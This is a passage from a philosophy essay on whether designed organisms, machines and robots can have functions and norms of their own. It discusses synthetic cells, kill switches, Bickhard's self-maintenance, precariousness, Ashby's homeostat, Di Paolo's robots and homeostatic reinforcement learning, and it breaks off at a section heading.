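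This makes Arto much less of a problem for the selected-effects account, but some of the problem remains. Before the first working protocell, no membrane had kept such a cell alive. The engineers may have kept earlier membranes because they were stable in a test tube or let the right molecules through. These are real selected effects, but keeping a cell alive was not among them. The first successful membrane would already be doing that, so on the organizational account it would have that function even before there was a second cell.

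Kingma also shows how hard it would be to build an organism with no selection history. If such cases are rare or imaginary, the accounts will usually give the same answer about which functions exist. They can still differ on what makes something a function, and so lead to different verdicts when designers want something that the cell does not need.

### What laboratories have built

Nicole Karafyllis, a German philosopher, introduced the term "biofact" for living things whose growth people have started or steered by technical means. The word joins "bios" (life) to "artifact". A biofact grows by itself even if its growth is the result of design, and the design is often not visible. Whose standard applies to a biofact's parts depends on what the biofact does for itself. Existing biofacts vary widely in this respect, so the term alone does not settle the question.

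In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced JCVI-syn1.0, a bacterium with a chemically synthesized genome. The genome, about 1.08 million base pairs long, was largely copied from a natural bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, with some small changes and four added "watermarks". The team put it into a cell of a related species. People had designed very little of the organism, since its sequence came from one living species and its membrane, ribosomes and enzymes came from another. But the new cell maintained all of these. The team estimated that after about 30 divisions, its descendants would contain none of the original cell's protein molecules, only ones they had built themselves.

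Goldraij (2024), in *The nature of proper functions in the products of synthetic biology*, applies Ruth Millikan's theory to the bacterium JCVI-syn1.0. Its parts have both functions that come from natural history and functions that come from the engineers' intentions. Goldraij concludes that nobody can yet build organisms whose functions rest on rational design alone, so JCVI-syn1.0 is not a Paley organism.

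The same institute's JCVI-syn3.0, from 2016, involved much more design. The team reduced the genome from the 901 genes of syn1.0 to 473, with about 531,000 base pairs. Their first attempt, based on existing knowledge of which genes a cell needs, did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes to find out which ones the cell needed to survive or grow well. The resulting cell divides about every three hours in a rich broth that supplies most of the small molecules it needs. When the team published, they did not know what 149 of the 473 genes did.

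Those 149 genes make it hard to claim that the parts of a designed organism get their functions from what the designer wanted each part to do. The team had no specific job in mind for these genes and kept them because the cell needed them. Each gene was contributing to the cell before anyone knew what it contributed. A selectionist can also explain this, since the genes have a long natural history and the team selected them again, but on either account the designers had to discover these functions.

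Synthetic cells can evolve in the laboratory after they are built, but their parts can have functions before then. In 2023 a group at Indiana University reported that it had let a close relative of syn3.0 with 493 genes evolve for 300 days, or about 2,000 generations. Removing so many genes had cut the cell's fitness by more than half, and evolution restored it. The new mutations now have a history of selection. But the membrane had kept cells alive since the first generation, so it did not become more functional during the experiment.

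Xenobots are designed at the level of cell arrangement, and their cells keep unaltered genomes. In 2020 researchers at the University of Vermont and Tufts University used an evolutionary algorithm to choose body shapes in simulation, then built some of them, each less than a millimetre wide, from skin and heart muscle cells of *Xenopus laevis* frog embryos. A xenobot can crawl and close a cut in its body, but it cannot eat, and it lives for about a week or ten days on the yolk stored in its cells. In 2021 the team reported that swimming clusters of about 3,000 cells could push loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new swimmers. This usually stopped after a generation or two, but a better shape extended it to four.

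On the organizational account, only some features of a xenobot have intrinsic functions. The membranes and energy-producing parts of its cells have them because they keep those cells alive. Healing a cut likewise helps maintain the whole body. The shape that the algorithm selected for crawling does little to maintain the xenobot, since crawling does not bring it food. That shape's function comes from the researchers' interest in making something that crawls.

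Bottom-up projects, which start from separate molecules, come closest to Arto's origin. In 2024 Christophe Danelon's group reported fatty vesicles containing DNA that encoded the proteins needed to copy it, and variants that copied better took over in successive rounds. To read the DNA, the vesicles used a kit of about three dozen purified proteins and ribosomes, mostly from the bacterium *E. coli*, which they could not rebuild when it wore out. In 2025 Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard made vesicles without biological material by shining green light on a mixture of simple molecules. These vesicles grew and gave rise to new ones. But the researchers supplied the ingredients and the light, and the vesicles did not make a set of parts with different roles, so it is doubtful that they meet the third condition.

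So the systems that fully meet the three conditions inherited most of their organization from natural life, while those that owe least to natural life do not yet maintain themselves as a cell does. Arto remains hypothetical, although the vesicles fall short because of what they cannot make or renew, and nothing in these experiments suggests that being designed prevents them from meeting the conditions.

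### When the design works against the cell

In the cases so far, designers who wanted the organism to live wanted roughly what it needed. A kill switch is something designers want but the organism doesn't need. In 2016 a group led by James Collins at MIT described a switch for *E. coli* called Deadman. The bacteria live as long as people supply a certain chemical. If the chemical runs out, as it would if the bacteria escaped, a genetic circuit makes the cell produce a toxin that kills it.

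The switch has a design function, which is to kill escaped cells. The cell produces the switch and copies it at every division, so the second condition holds, and a bacterium easily meets the third. But the switch does not help maintain the cell. It uses some resources when idle and destroys the cell when it fires. On the organizational account, it has no function for the cell. It is not a dysfunctional part of the cell either, because it was never supposed to do anything for the cell.

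Now suppose that a mutation disables the switch. This is a serious malfunction by the engineers' standard. A common target for such systems, from US National Institutes of Health guidelines, is that no more than one cell in 100 million should escape. But nothing has gone wrong by the cell's own standard, and the cell may even be slightly better off. Such mutants can outgrow the others, which is one reason kill switches are hard to keep working. If the switch instead fires by mistake in a well-supplied tank, the result is bad by both standards, because the cell dies and the engineers lose a useful cell.

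Basl's account makes this harder to describe. If the designers' choices give Arto an interest in having a working membrane, then a kill switch built into Arto would seem to give it an interest in dying when the switch is triggered. Holm raised a similar problem with the OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse engineered to develop cancer. On a selected-effects account, the function of the gene responsible is to cause cancer, but cancer is not in the mouse's interest. The organizational account avoids the problem because it defines a part's function by what the part contributes to maintaining the whole animal.

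Kingma thinks that conflicts of this kind are only apparent. She discusses a synthetic immune cell that lets a virus infect it and then destroys itself along with the virus. People will keep making such cells only if they self-destruct, so self-destruction helps the lineage spread, just as a soldier ant's death can help its colony. By the same reasoning, a bacterium that lost its kill switch would malfunction biologically as well as technically. This is plausible as long as the bacterium's future depends on people. In a river, however, the mutant would leave descendants and the intact cell would not. Whether losing the switch is a biological malfunction therefore depends on which environment one considers. On the organizational account, the environment makes no such difference, because the switch does nothing to maintain the cell in either place.

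Natural cell suicide is a better reason to doubt the organizational verdict. Some bacteria infected by a virus kill themselves before it can multiply, which protects their neighbours. It is hard to deny that this mechanism has a function. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argues that on the standard organizational account, apoptotic traits (those that cause cell suicide) cannot have functions. Her solution is to let a trait function for the good of either the system it belongs to or other systems of the same type. That would cover the infected bacterium but not obviously Deadman, since a bacterium that dies in a river does nothing for its relatives in the tank, unless its escape would have led people to destroy them.

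Engineers can also build containment into parts that the cell needs. In 2015 a group led by George Church at Harvard redesigned essential proteins in *E. coli* to work only with an amino acid that does not exist in nature. Each of these proteins helps to keep the cell alive, so it has an intrinsic function, but its makers also rely on it to stop the cell from surviving outside the laboratory. A mutation that lets the protein work with an ordinary amino acid defeats the engineers' purpose but makes the protein more useful to the cell, while a mutation that disables the protein kills the cell and so contains it completely.

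## Must a system depend on its own activity to go on existing?

On the organizational account, a part's function depends on what the part does to maintain the system, and only something that would otherwise break down needs maintaining. A bacterium in warm broth soon breaks up if it stops working, whereas a robot can sit switched off in a cupboard for years and still work when turned on. Several theorists think this difference decides which systems can have norms of their own. If so, a machine could have all the right relations between its parts and still lack intrinsic functions, because it would go on existing whatever it did.

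### Two ways of lasting

In *The Interactivist Model*, Mark Bickhard divides lasting things into two broad classes. Some, such as atoms, last unless something hits them with more than a certain amount of energy. Bickhard calls this energy-well stability, because the atom is like a ball that stays at the bottom of a well until something knocks it out. Such things can last for billions of years, even in complete isolation. Others last only while a continuing flow of energy or matter keeps them far from equilibrium. A bacterium sealed off from its surroundings eventually uses up what it has and dies.

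Rocks belong to the first class. Christensen and Bickhard point out in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* that a rock's molecular lattice holds it together long after the magma that formed it has cooled. A damaged rock does not repair itself, and a rock split in two becomes two smaller rocks, each held together the same way. Cutting a cell in two at an arbitrary point usually kills it, because the cut disrupts the ongoing processes that hold the cell together.

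A switched-off robot is like the rock, since its metal and silicon keep their shape without power from the battery. When the robot is switched on, the current moves its arms but still doesn't hold them together.

A system can be far from equilibrium without maintaining itself. Bickhard mentions a vat that pumps keep supplied with chemicals. The reactions in the vat would stop without that supply, but it is the pumps that maintain it. A candle flame, by contrast, helps maintain the conditions it needs, but it cannot do anything different when the wax runs low.

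Some bacteria swim straight ahead while the sugar around them is getting more concentrated, and tumble into a new, possibly better direction when it is getting less concentrated. Swimming straight ahead helps to maintain the bacterium only when it leads to more sugar, and the bacterium detects whether it does. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the system maintains its ability to maintain itself when conditions change.

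It can be hard to tell whether a system is selecting among options or just following physical laws. A tree bent by the wind springs back, and a flame recovers from a small puff of air. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, discuss these cases using the biologist Howard Pattee's view that a system actively compensates for a disturbance only if it has internal constraints that can steer its processes in one of several directions. The tree and the flame have no such constraints. A thermostat does, but neither of its options keeps it in existence, so recursive self-maintenance requires more than the ability to select.

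### Bickhard's argument for norms

Christensen and Bickhard argue that norms arise only in systems that are far from equilibrium. Such a system goes on existing only if something keeps it in that condition, so a process that helps to do this is useful to the system. If the process succeeds, the system continues, and if it fails, the system falls back to equilibrium and ceases to exist. This physical difference is the basis for the distinction between functional and dysfunctional. A rock continues to exist without any internal activity, so no process in it can succeed or fail at keeping it going.

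This explains why having conditions of existence is not enough. A rock exists only while it stays below its melting point, but no activity of its own keeps it cool.

Unlike most theories of function, which start from parts, Christensen and Bickhard's starts from processes. Their simplest case is a system of three processes, each of which can continue only while the other two stay within a certain range. On this view, dysfunction is fundamentally an unmet requirement. When a heart stops, the basic failure is that the cells no longer get the flow of fluid they need. Whether the heart is doing what natural selection favoured hearts for is secondary.

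One advantage of this approach is that we can use it to judge how serious a failure is. Every process in the body depends on the metabolism of cells, which depends on circulation, so heart failure is lethal. Mild short-sightedness directly affects only the coordination of sight and movement, and an animal may make up for it by listening more carefully. A selected-effects theory counts both as dysfunctions but doesn't rank them by severity.

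The theory explains norms by a system's success in generating itself, which might seem circular because success is already a normative notion. Christensen and Bickhard reply that they use two physical conditions, that the system holds together as a whole and that its processes do work. These conditions are independent, since rocks hold together without doing work and many processes do work that doesn't help to hold anything together. This answers the charge of circularity, but not Corti's objection that a causal loop contains no "ought".

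Bickhard replies to the more general doctrine, usually traced to David Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is". On the standard reconstruction of Hume's argument, a new term can enter a conclusion only through a definition, and we can always replace the term with its definition. Factual premises therefore give only factual conclusions. Bickhard objects that some definitions do not allow this replacement. For example, David Hilbert's axioms for geometry define "point" and "line" only by how they relate to each other, so no phrase can replace either word.

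If Bickhard is right about definitions, one general argument against deriving norms from facts fails. But that wouldn't show that being far from equilibrium produces norms, and Corti's objection does not depend on that argument. Bickhard's own claim is fairly modest. He says in a note that stability is not itself normative, but only the property relative to which a contribution counts as useful.

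### Rebuilding the constraints

When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the resulting howl helps sustain itself. Christensen and Bickhard use this example to show that positive feedback is not enough for the kind of system they have in mind. The howl depends almost entirely on an amplifier that it did not make. A cell, by contrast, contains the equipment that turns energy into useful forms.

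Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno turn this into a stricter requirement, which they call basic autonomy. It builds on an idea from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, which Moreno and colleagues explain. Energy does work only when something channels its release. Hot gas pushes a piston when a cylinder confines it, but in the open air it just spreads out. The cylinder is a constraint, and making a constraint takes work. In a cell, constraints such as enzymes channel energy into work, and some of that work goes into building more enzymes. A car engine has no such loop, because its work turns the wheels and never makes a cylinder.

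According to Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno, in *A Universal Definition of Life*, a system with basic autonomy continuously builds and rebuilds the components and constraints responsible for its organization. Some of the reactions this takes, such as assembling a protein, need energy and will not happen by themselves. The system has to drive them by coupling them to reactions that release energy, such as breaking down sugar.

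Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues think that a minimal cell must solve three problems to keep itself in existence. It has to avoid taking in so much water that it bursts, coordinate its reactions in space and time, and transfer energy efficiently. To do this, it needs at least a membrane, a set of catalysts and some energy carriers, such as the molecule ATP. Moreno and colleagues give the example of a cell pumping ions across its membrane to keep from bursting. Pumping takes energy from reactions inside the cell, and those reactions would stop if the cell burst.

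Recursive self-maintenance concerns how a system chooses what to do, while basic autonomy concerns whether it makes the equipment it uses to act. A bacterium has both. A machine might choose well among its options but still rely on a factory for every part.

Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues also claim that only chemical systems can begin to control their own flow of matter and energy, because systems that work purely by the motion of bodies cannot produce a wide enough variety of constraints. The definition of basic autonomy refers to constraints and flows of energy, so it would stand even if this claim about chemistry were false. They think that life requires the capacity for open-ended evolution as well as basic autonomy. A system could therefore satisfy their requirement for basic autonomy without being alive by their definition, although they admit that we might hesitate to call it lifeless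 if we found it in a test tube.

Basic autonomy can sensibly require a system to keep rebuilding enough of its constraints to stay in existence, as a tree does by growing new vessels each year. Many organisms would fail a requirement to rebuild every constraint. Water rises through a tree in dead vessels, which the tree grew but does not renew, and an adult human cannot regrow tooth enamel, yet vessels and enamel plainly have functions. If rebuilding enough constraints is sufficient, a machine could contain some durable parts and still have basic autonomy.

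### Precariousness

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that organisms have a concern for their own existence because they depend on their own activity to go on existing. An animal's food becomes part of its body, which its metabolism continually produces, whereas fuel only passes through a car, which remains the same object whether or not anyone fills the tank. Jonas called the organism's situation a "needful freedom" because an organism can survive the replacement of its matter but must always find more. He attributed some degree of inwardness even to the simplest forms of life.

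Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, turned Jonas's idea into a condition we can apply to a system's parts. In *Extended Life* (2009), he calls a system precarious if its component processes would tend to run down without the organization of the whole, even if other physical conditions stayed the same. The enzymes in a cell meet this condition because they decay and only the cell replaces them, whereas a clock's gears would last just as long outside the clock.

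The argument from precariousness to norms moves from the system to its parts in the same way as Mossio and colleagues' argument, but it starts from decay. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The parts and processes of a precarious system run down unless the system's activity sustains them.
2. So the system will not go on existing by default, and whether it does depends partly on what it does.
3. Some of the things it might do would keep it going, and others would let it run down.
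4. The system therefore does well or badly by a standard of its own when it does one or the other. (This is the disputed step.)

Precariousness strengthens the first three steps by explaining why continued existence takes effort in an organism but not in a rock. It gives less support to step 4. A hurricane also runs down if its circulation stops, and few people think that it does badly when it weakens over land. Di Paolo's 2005 argument that a system must also be adaptive offers a way to exclude the hurricane. An adaptive system can register when it is approaching its limits and change course in time. This is close to Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance, and it allows a system to do better or worse before it dies. But the ability to register and respond to danger is one more fact about how the system works, so a critic who rejected step 4 for a hurricane could also reject it for a hurricane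 that had this ability.

Jonas would fill the gap with the organism's concern for itself. He thought we recognize such concern because we are living bodies ourselves. Moreno and colleagues take from him the idea that living beings recognize life without analysing it into parts. This may be true, but it is no longer an argument from physics. It would also be hard to apply to a machine, because examining the machine's organization would not tell us whether it had such concern.

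Dormant organisms pose a different problem. Clinics can keep a human embryo in liquid nitrogen for decades with practically no metabolism, and it may still develop after thawing. While frozen, it is about as precarious as the robot in the cupboard. It seems wrong to conclude that its parts lose their functions in the freezer and regain them afterwards. A defender of precariousness can reply that the condition applies to a system in the circumstances where it is active. A warm embryo that stops metabolizing dies, whereas a robot can stop at its normal working temperature and lose nothing.

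### Is organization enough?

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela are often cited for the opposite view, that only organization matters. In the early 1970s, they introduced the term "autopoiesis" for a network of processes that continually produces its own components and forms a distinct unit in space. They remarked that a machine's organization fixes only the relations its components must have to one another, not the properties of those components, so many different materials could realize the same organization. If functions depend on organization alone, it should not matter whether the components are proteins, metal parts or something else.

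People sometimes draw more from this remark than it supports. Even if a system doesn't require any particular material, it may still have to be made of something that decays and needs replacing. Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis includes the production and destruction of components, so it already involves turnover. They also did not offer autopoiesis as a source of norms. They wanted to explain organisms without teleology, as Moreno and colleagues note, and Varela moved closer to Kant's view of organisms as natural purposes only at the end of his life.

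The harder question is whether the turnover has to be physical. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer simulation of a minimal cell. On a two-dimensional grid, a catalyst turned simple elements into links, which joined into a chain around it. Sometimes a link disintegrated, and the catalyst produced others that could close the gap. Under the rules of the grid, the chain runs down unless the process inside renews it. But in the computer, a link disintegrates only because the program changes a record, and anyone can stop the decay by pausing the program.

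Margaret Boden's *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999) distinguishes three senses of "metabolism." In the first, a thing only has to depend on energy, as anything in a running computer does, including a simulated cell. In the second, an individual stores energy and uses it for its activities, as some robots with batteries do. In the third, the individual uses its energy to produce and maintain its own body through many interlocking exchanges. Boden argues that life requires metabolism in the third sense, which excludes virtual creatures and robots that lack a biochemistry.

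Her conclusion is about life, and an organizational theorist could accept it while allowing functions in things that aren't alive. But there are also reasons to think that organization without energy is not enough for functions. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues object that the definition of autopoiesis gives thermodynamics no role in explaining how a living system works. Moreno and colleagues report Di Paolo's observation that a network of autopoietic processes would still be autopoietic if it ran backwards in time. The definition therefore does not distinguish running down from building up. An account of maintenance needs that distinction, because maintaining something means opposing change in a particular direction.

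It seems reasonable, then, for a theory to be neutral about what a system is made of but not about energy and decay. A metal system could have intrinsic functions if its parts wore out and its own activity renewed them. This condition excludes familiar machines whose parts last without being renewed by the machine's activity, although some roboticists have tried to build more precarious machines.

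### A pattern that needs constant upkeep

Parts of an ordinary computer do decay within a fraction of a second. Most of a computer's main memory consists of dynamic memory cells, each of which stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep refreshing it. The industry standard for DDR4 memory, which came into use in the 2010s, requires the chip to refresh every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds at normal temperatures, and twice as often when it is hot. The newer DDR5 standard sets the normal interval at 32 milliseconds.

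To refresh a row of cells, an amplifier circuit detects whether each capacitor is closer to full or to empty, then fills or drains it completely. The old charge therefore helps determine the new one. If a full capacitor leaks too much before the refresh, the amplifier reads it as empty and drains it, so the error persists.

A pattern of stored charge is far from equilibrium and needs continual upkeep, so it meets the requirement that excludes the rock. This does not show that it maintains itself. The charge determines what the amplifier writes, but it does not make the amplifier write, supply the power or build the circuit. The pattern is like a text that survives because scribes keep copying it. It also closely parallels Bickhard's vat, with the refresh circuit in place of the pumps. The pattern lacks recursive self-maintenance because it has no options to switch between, and it falls well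 short of basic autonomy because it rebuilds none of the constraints that channel the current.

Even if we treat the whole chip as the system, so that the refreshing happens inside it, the system does not depend on refreshing to go on existing. When refreshing stops, the chip loses only its data, and the transistors and wires that do the refreshing would last for years with the power off. Only the charge is precarious, and it does not maintain the circuit that refreshes it. In a cell, by contrast, the enzymes that do the maintaining also need to be maintained. The chip also fails the second of the 2009 conditions, because a factory produced its capacitors and amplifiers and the chip does nothing to renew them.

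A small change to the example would close part of this gap. Suppose the bits in the memory made up a program that sent the commands to refresh that memory. If enough bits decayed, the commands would stop and the rest of the program would soon be lost. The stored pattern would then help to maintain itself, much as a flame does, and it would be physically precarious. If that were enough to give a system norms of its own, a few lines of code would have them. The program would still fail the stricter requirement of basic autonomy, because every command would pass through transistors that the program could not make or repair.

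## Do robots that regulate internal variables have norms of their own?

A body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and many other quantities within the limits it needs to stay alive, a process called homeostasis. Engineers can imitate this by choosing a few quantities inside a machine and making the machine act whenever one of them drifts outside set limits. Unlike a candle flame, such a machine can change its behaviour when things go wrong. It also seems to have a standard that it can meet or miss, but whether that standard is the machine's own depends on what fixes the limits.

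### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the best-known early machine of this kind, the homeostat, in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. Each magnet's position determined how much current its unit sent to the others, and these currents moved the other magnets, so a push on one disturbed all four. Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either settled back to the centre or swung out as far as they could go.

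When a magnet in Ashby's homeostat went too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 positions, which gave the unit new connections that Ashby had chosen at random. The switch kept moving every few seconds until the magnet stayed within its limits. The four switches gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection, so that a current that used to correct a magnet now pushed it further out, the homeostat would run through new settings until one worked. He called this ability ultrastability.

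Ashby meant the homeostat to illustrate a theory about animals. Santos, Husbands and Froese explain in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* that he counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an animal's "essential variables" within physiological limits. Some of these variables, such as blood oxygen, are lethal when they leave these limits, while others, such as heat on the skin, only indicate a threat. An animal's limits depend on what it can survive, whereas the homeostat's depended on how Ashby had set up the switches, and a magnet that passed its limit did the machine no harm.

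### Di Paolo's inverted robots

People who wear goggles that distort their vision are clumsy at first, but many eventually adapt. Evolution is unlikely to have prepared anyone for the goggles, so the psychologist James Taylor used Ashby's theory to explain the recovery in 1962. Froese and Ziemke describe in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009) how Ezequiel Di Paolo tried the idea on a simulated robot in 2000.

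The robot had left and right light sensors and a small neural network that controlled its movement. Lights appeared one at a time, and the robot had to approach each one. Di Paolo developed the networks with an evolutionary algorithm, which selects and varies the best ones over many generations. The algorithm scored them on how well the robot approached the lights and how well the neurons kept their firing rates within a certain range.

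Whenever a neuron fired outside this range, a rule changed the strengths of the connections leading into it. Santos and colleagues, who followed Di Paolo's method closely in a later model, give four versions of the rule. The simplest that changes anything is

Δw = δ · η · p · zⱼ · zᵢ

Here Δw is the change in the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and zⱼ and zᵢ are the outputs of the two neurons. The evolutionary algorithm sets the rate η, and δ stops the connection from growing beyond a maximum strength. The most important term, p, is zero while neuron i is within its range and positive or negative when it is outside. A neuron's incoming connections therefore change only while it is outside its range.

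Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors of robots that had evolved only with normal vision. At first they avoided the light, which drove their neurons out of range. The connections began to change, and some robots eventually approached the lights again. They could also adapt to other disruptions that had never occurred during their evolution.

The rule does not refer to light, however. The robots recovered because evolution happened to link stable firing to approaching lights. Froese and Ziemke point out that a network could also bring its neurons back into range while the robot went on behaving badly. That robot would have recovered completely by the only standard built into the rule.

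In the later model, even the initial failure was designed. Santos and colleagues swapped the sensors every 250 seconds during evolution. They scored agents higher for being unstable and missing the light under inverted vision early in life, and for succeeding later. The best agent turned in circles after the first swap and needed about 10,000 seconds of simulated time before it could approach the light well with either sensor arrangement.

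By 2003 Di Paolo had concluded that robots like his still lacked something fundamental. He thought such a robot "cares about what it is doing" only in a figurative sense. A model of an organism, he argued, has to allow for the system becoming something quite different at any moment, but his robot is still the same robot when its neurons leave their range.

Perhaps something in the robot's behaviour, if not its body, depends on the robot's own activity. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could have an identity of their own beyond that of the organism. A habit often lasts because somebody keeps practising it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also look for norms in behaviour, and treat error as a lack of coordination among an agent's goals and ways of acting. On this approach, a robot could make mistakes by the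 standard of its own habits even if its body would last without them. The inversion robots are a poor example because their connections do not change while the neurons are in range, so a habit would not fade from disuse. Habits that did fade would resemble the program that refreshes its own memory, and would also rely on equipment they could not renew.

### Froese and Ziemke's two requirements

Froese and Ziemke think that a machine needs constitutive autonomy to have purposes of its own. A system has constitutive autonomy if it is a distinct whole that is organizationally closed and precarious. But this gives only a crude standard, because every event that does not destroy the system counts as equally good. They therefore add Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity: the system must be able to register danger and change course.

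Di Paolo's robots have a weak form of adaptivity, since they regulate themselves in relation to limits that somebody else imposed. To show why this is not enough, Froese and Ziemke use an example from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who count a robot on a table as cognitive if it keeps moving without falling off the edge. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. Under this rule, the robot would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to it. Similarly, a designer can label two of a robot's inputs "hunger" and "thirst", but the labels do not make it need food or water.

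A simulated cell, also by Bourgine and Stewart, illustrates what would meet the first requirement. Like the cell that Varela, Maturana and Uribe simulated in 1974, it mends holes in its boundary with material made inside. In Bourgine and Stewart's model, the membrane helps make that material and also keeps it from escaping. Froese and Ziemke accept this as a model of constitutive autonomy, but note that researchers disagree about whether a simulation of an autonomous system can itself be autonomous.

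That cell cannot adapt. In a related simulation by Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki, the membrane breaks and mends more often on the side facing away from the richer supply of raw material, so the cell drifts towards it. To meet both requirements, a cell would also have to regulate this process, for example by changing how quickly it removes pieces of membrane when material runs short. Nobody had produced such a system when Froese and Ziemke wrote.

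They also argue that neither direct design nor artificial evolution can produce constitutive autonomy, because in both cases a designer must specify the system. In their view, the designer should instead create conditions in which a system forms itself. In 2008 Froese and Di Paolo were more hopeful about artificial evolution, although their own evolved model failed to meet all the criteria.

Ruling out direct design seems too strict. The bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 maintains itself although people chose its genes, and a designed robot could have constitutive autonomy in the same way.

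### Moving the set point

Reinforcement learning shows more exactly what is wrong with imposed limits. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward, and a programmer normally decides what earns it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derive rewards from the needs of the body. Their theory is about animals, but the same formulas would work for a robot.

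Each regulated quantity has a set point, its ideal value. If hᵢ is the present value of a quantity and sᵢ is its set point, then drive, D, combines all the deviations from the set points:

D = (Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how much large deviations count. To match the behaviour of animals, Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, so that the same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. When both are 2, drive is simply the straight-line distance from the set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

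r = D(before) − D(after)

A robot might regulate its battery charge, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the temperature of its motors. Suppose the set point for charge is 90. The charge is now 50, which is 40 too low, and the motors are 30 degrees too hot. With n and m both equal to 2, drive is √(40² + 30²) = 50. At a charging station, the robot's charge rises to 70 and its motors cool by 15 degrees. The deviations are then 20 and 15, so drive falls to √(20² + 15²) = 25, and the reward is 50 − 25 = 25. A robot that learns from such rewards will tend to return to the station.

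Suppose the designer moves the set point for charge from 90 to 5 and changes nothing else. Before the visit, the charge of 50 is 45 too high, and drive is about 54. After the visit, the charge is 65 too high and drive is about 67, so the same visit now earns a reward of about −13, even though it cooled the motors. If the robot ran its battery down from 50 to 5 with its motors still 30 degrees too hot, drive would fall to 30 and the reward would be about 24. The robot would learn to avoid the charger and drain its battery.

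Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and staying near the set points come to the same thing, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Suppose that a reward at time t counts for γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If drive stays within bounds over an unlimited future, then

total reward = starting drive − k × total drive over time

where later drive counts for less in the same way, and k is a positive number (−ln γ). The starting drive is fixed, so the only way to get more reward in total is to have less drive. If γ were 1, total reward would depend only on drive at the beginning and the end, and an animal could overheat dangerously along the way without losing any reward.

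The proof holds for any set points, so it applies to the robot with a set point of 5. By the theory's standard, that robot behaves optimally when it empties its battery. Keramati and Gutkin can take the set points as given because they are explaining animals, whose set points mostly suit what they need to survive.

An animal's set point can also be wrong. If a mutation made someone's body keep its temperature at 20°C, the person would die, however precisely the body did so. In terms of Barandiaran's model cell, the regulation would be malfunctional, because it would push the body towards a region where it could not survive. The robot has no such region for charge. When its battery is empty, it stops until somebody recharges it. A set point of 5 is therefore a mistake by the standard of an owner who wants the robot to work, but not by a standard of the robot's own.

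### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers have tried to solve this problem by making machines vulnerable. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials with many sensors, so that the robots could detect damage to their bodies and act to prevent it. They suggested that a machine that had to look after itself might develop something like feelings, which would help it judge what to do.

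Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, criticize earlier homeostatic systems, including Di Paolo's, because their homeostasis was imposed from outside. Designers programmed these systems to keep certain values within a range and labelled the values "homeostatic", but the systems' own operation was not impaired when the values left that range. Man and colleagues instead built a neural network that regulates its own learning rate, which determines how much the network changes after each example.

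The network learns to recognize handwritten digits, and "ingesting" a digit can change the network. In the main example, ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raises the learning rate, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowers it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program simulates the network twice on recent images, once at the present learning rate and once at the rate that would result from ingesting the current digit. If the second simulation is more accurate, the program adopts the new rate.

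To test the network in a changing environment, Man and colleagues repeatedly picked two digits and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every 0 counted as a 9. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly less accurate with up to about 10 swaps per pass through the training images. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell nearly to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. When calm and turbulent periods alternated, the homeostatic network raised its learning rate in the turbulent periods but hardly lowered it afterwards.

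These results show that adjusting the learning rate can help a network cope with change, but not that vulnerability helps. The program tries out a new rate and keeps it if it works better, which would probably be useful even if digits had nothing to do with the choice of rates. Man and colleagues compared the network with versions whose rates were constant or changed randomly, but not with versions that used standard methods for adjusting learning, such as Adam. The network may also be less vulnerable than they suggest. In their pseudocode, if the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the program tests a higher learning rate and either adopts it or keeps the old one, so the mistake does not expose the network to an effect it failed to predict.

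People also set the network's task and the standard it has to meet. Accuracy means agreement with labels that the experimenters supply and, in this case, keep swapping. The network can lose its competence at the task. If the learning rate fell to zero, it would stop learning, but all its connections would remain.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between an agent evaluating its own behaviour and an agent having its own criteria for doing so. A reinforcement learning agent uses rewards to assess the results of its behaviour, but the criteria for those rewards come from outside the agent. Some researchers have made agents less dependent on such criteria, for example by rewarding them for getting better at predicting their surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton consider these methods a step forward, but say that norms arising from an agent's own organization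 remain "unrealized".

They also ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and mention maintaining battery charge, hardware integrity or learned competence as possible answers. Battery charge and learned competence are weak answers because a machine can lose either and still exist. Hardware damage is more serious, so soft robots seem more promising than a network with an adjustable learning rate.

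### When the limit is a real breaking point

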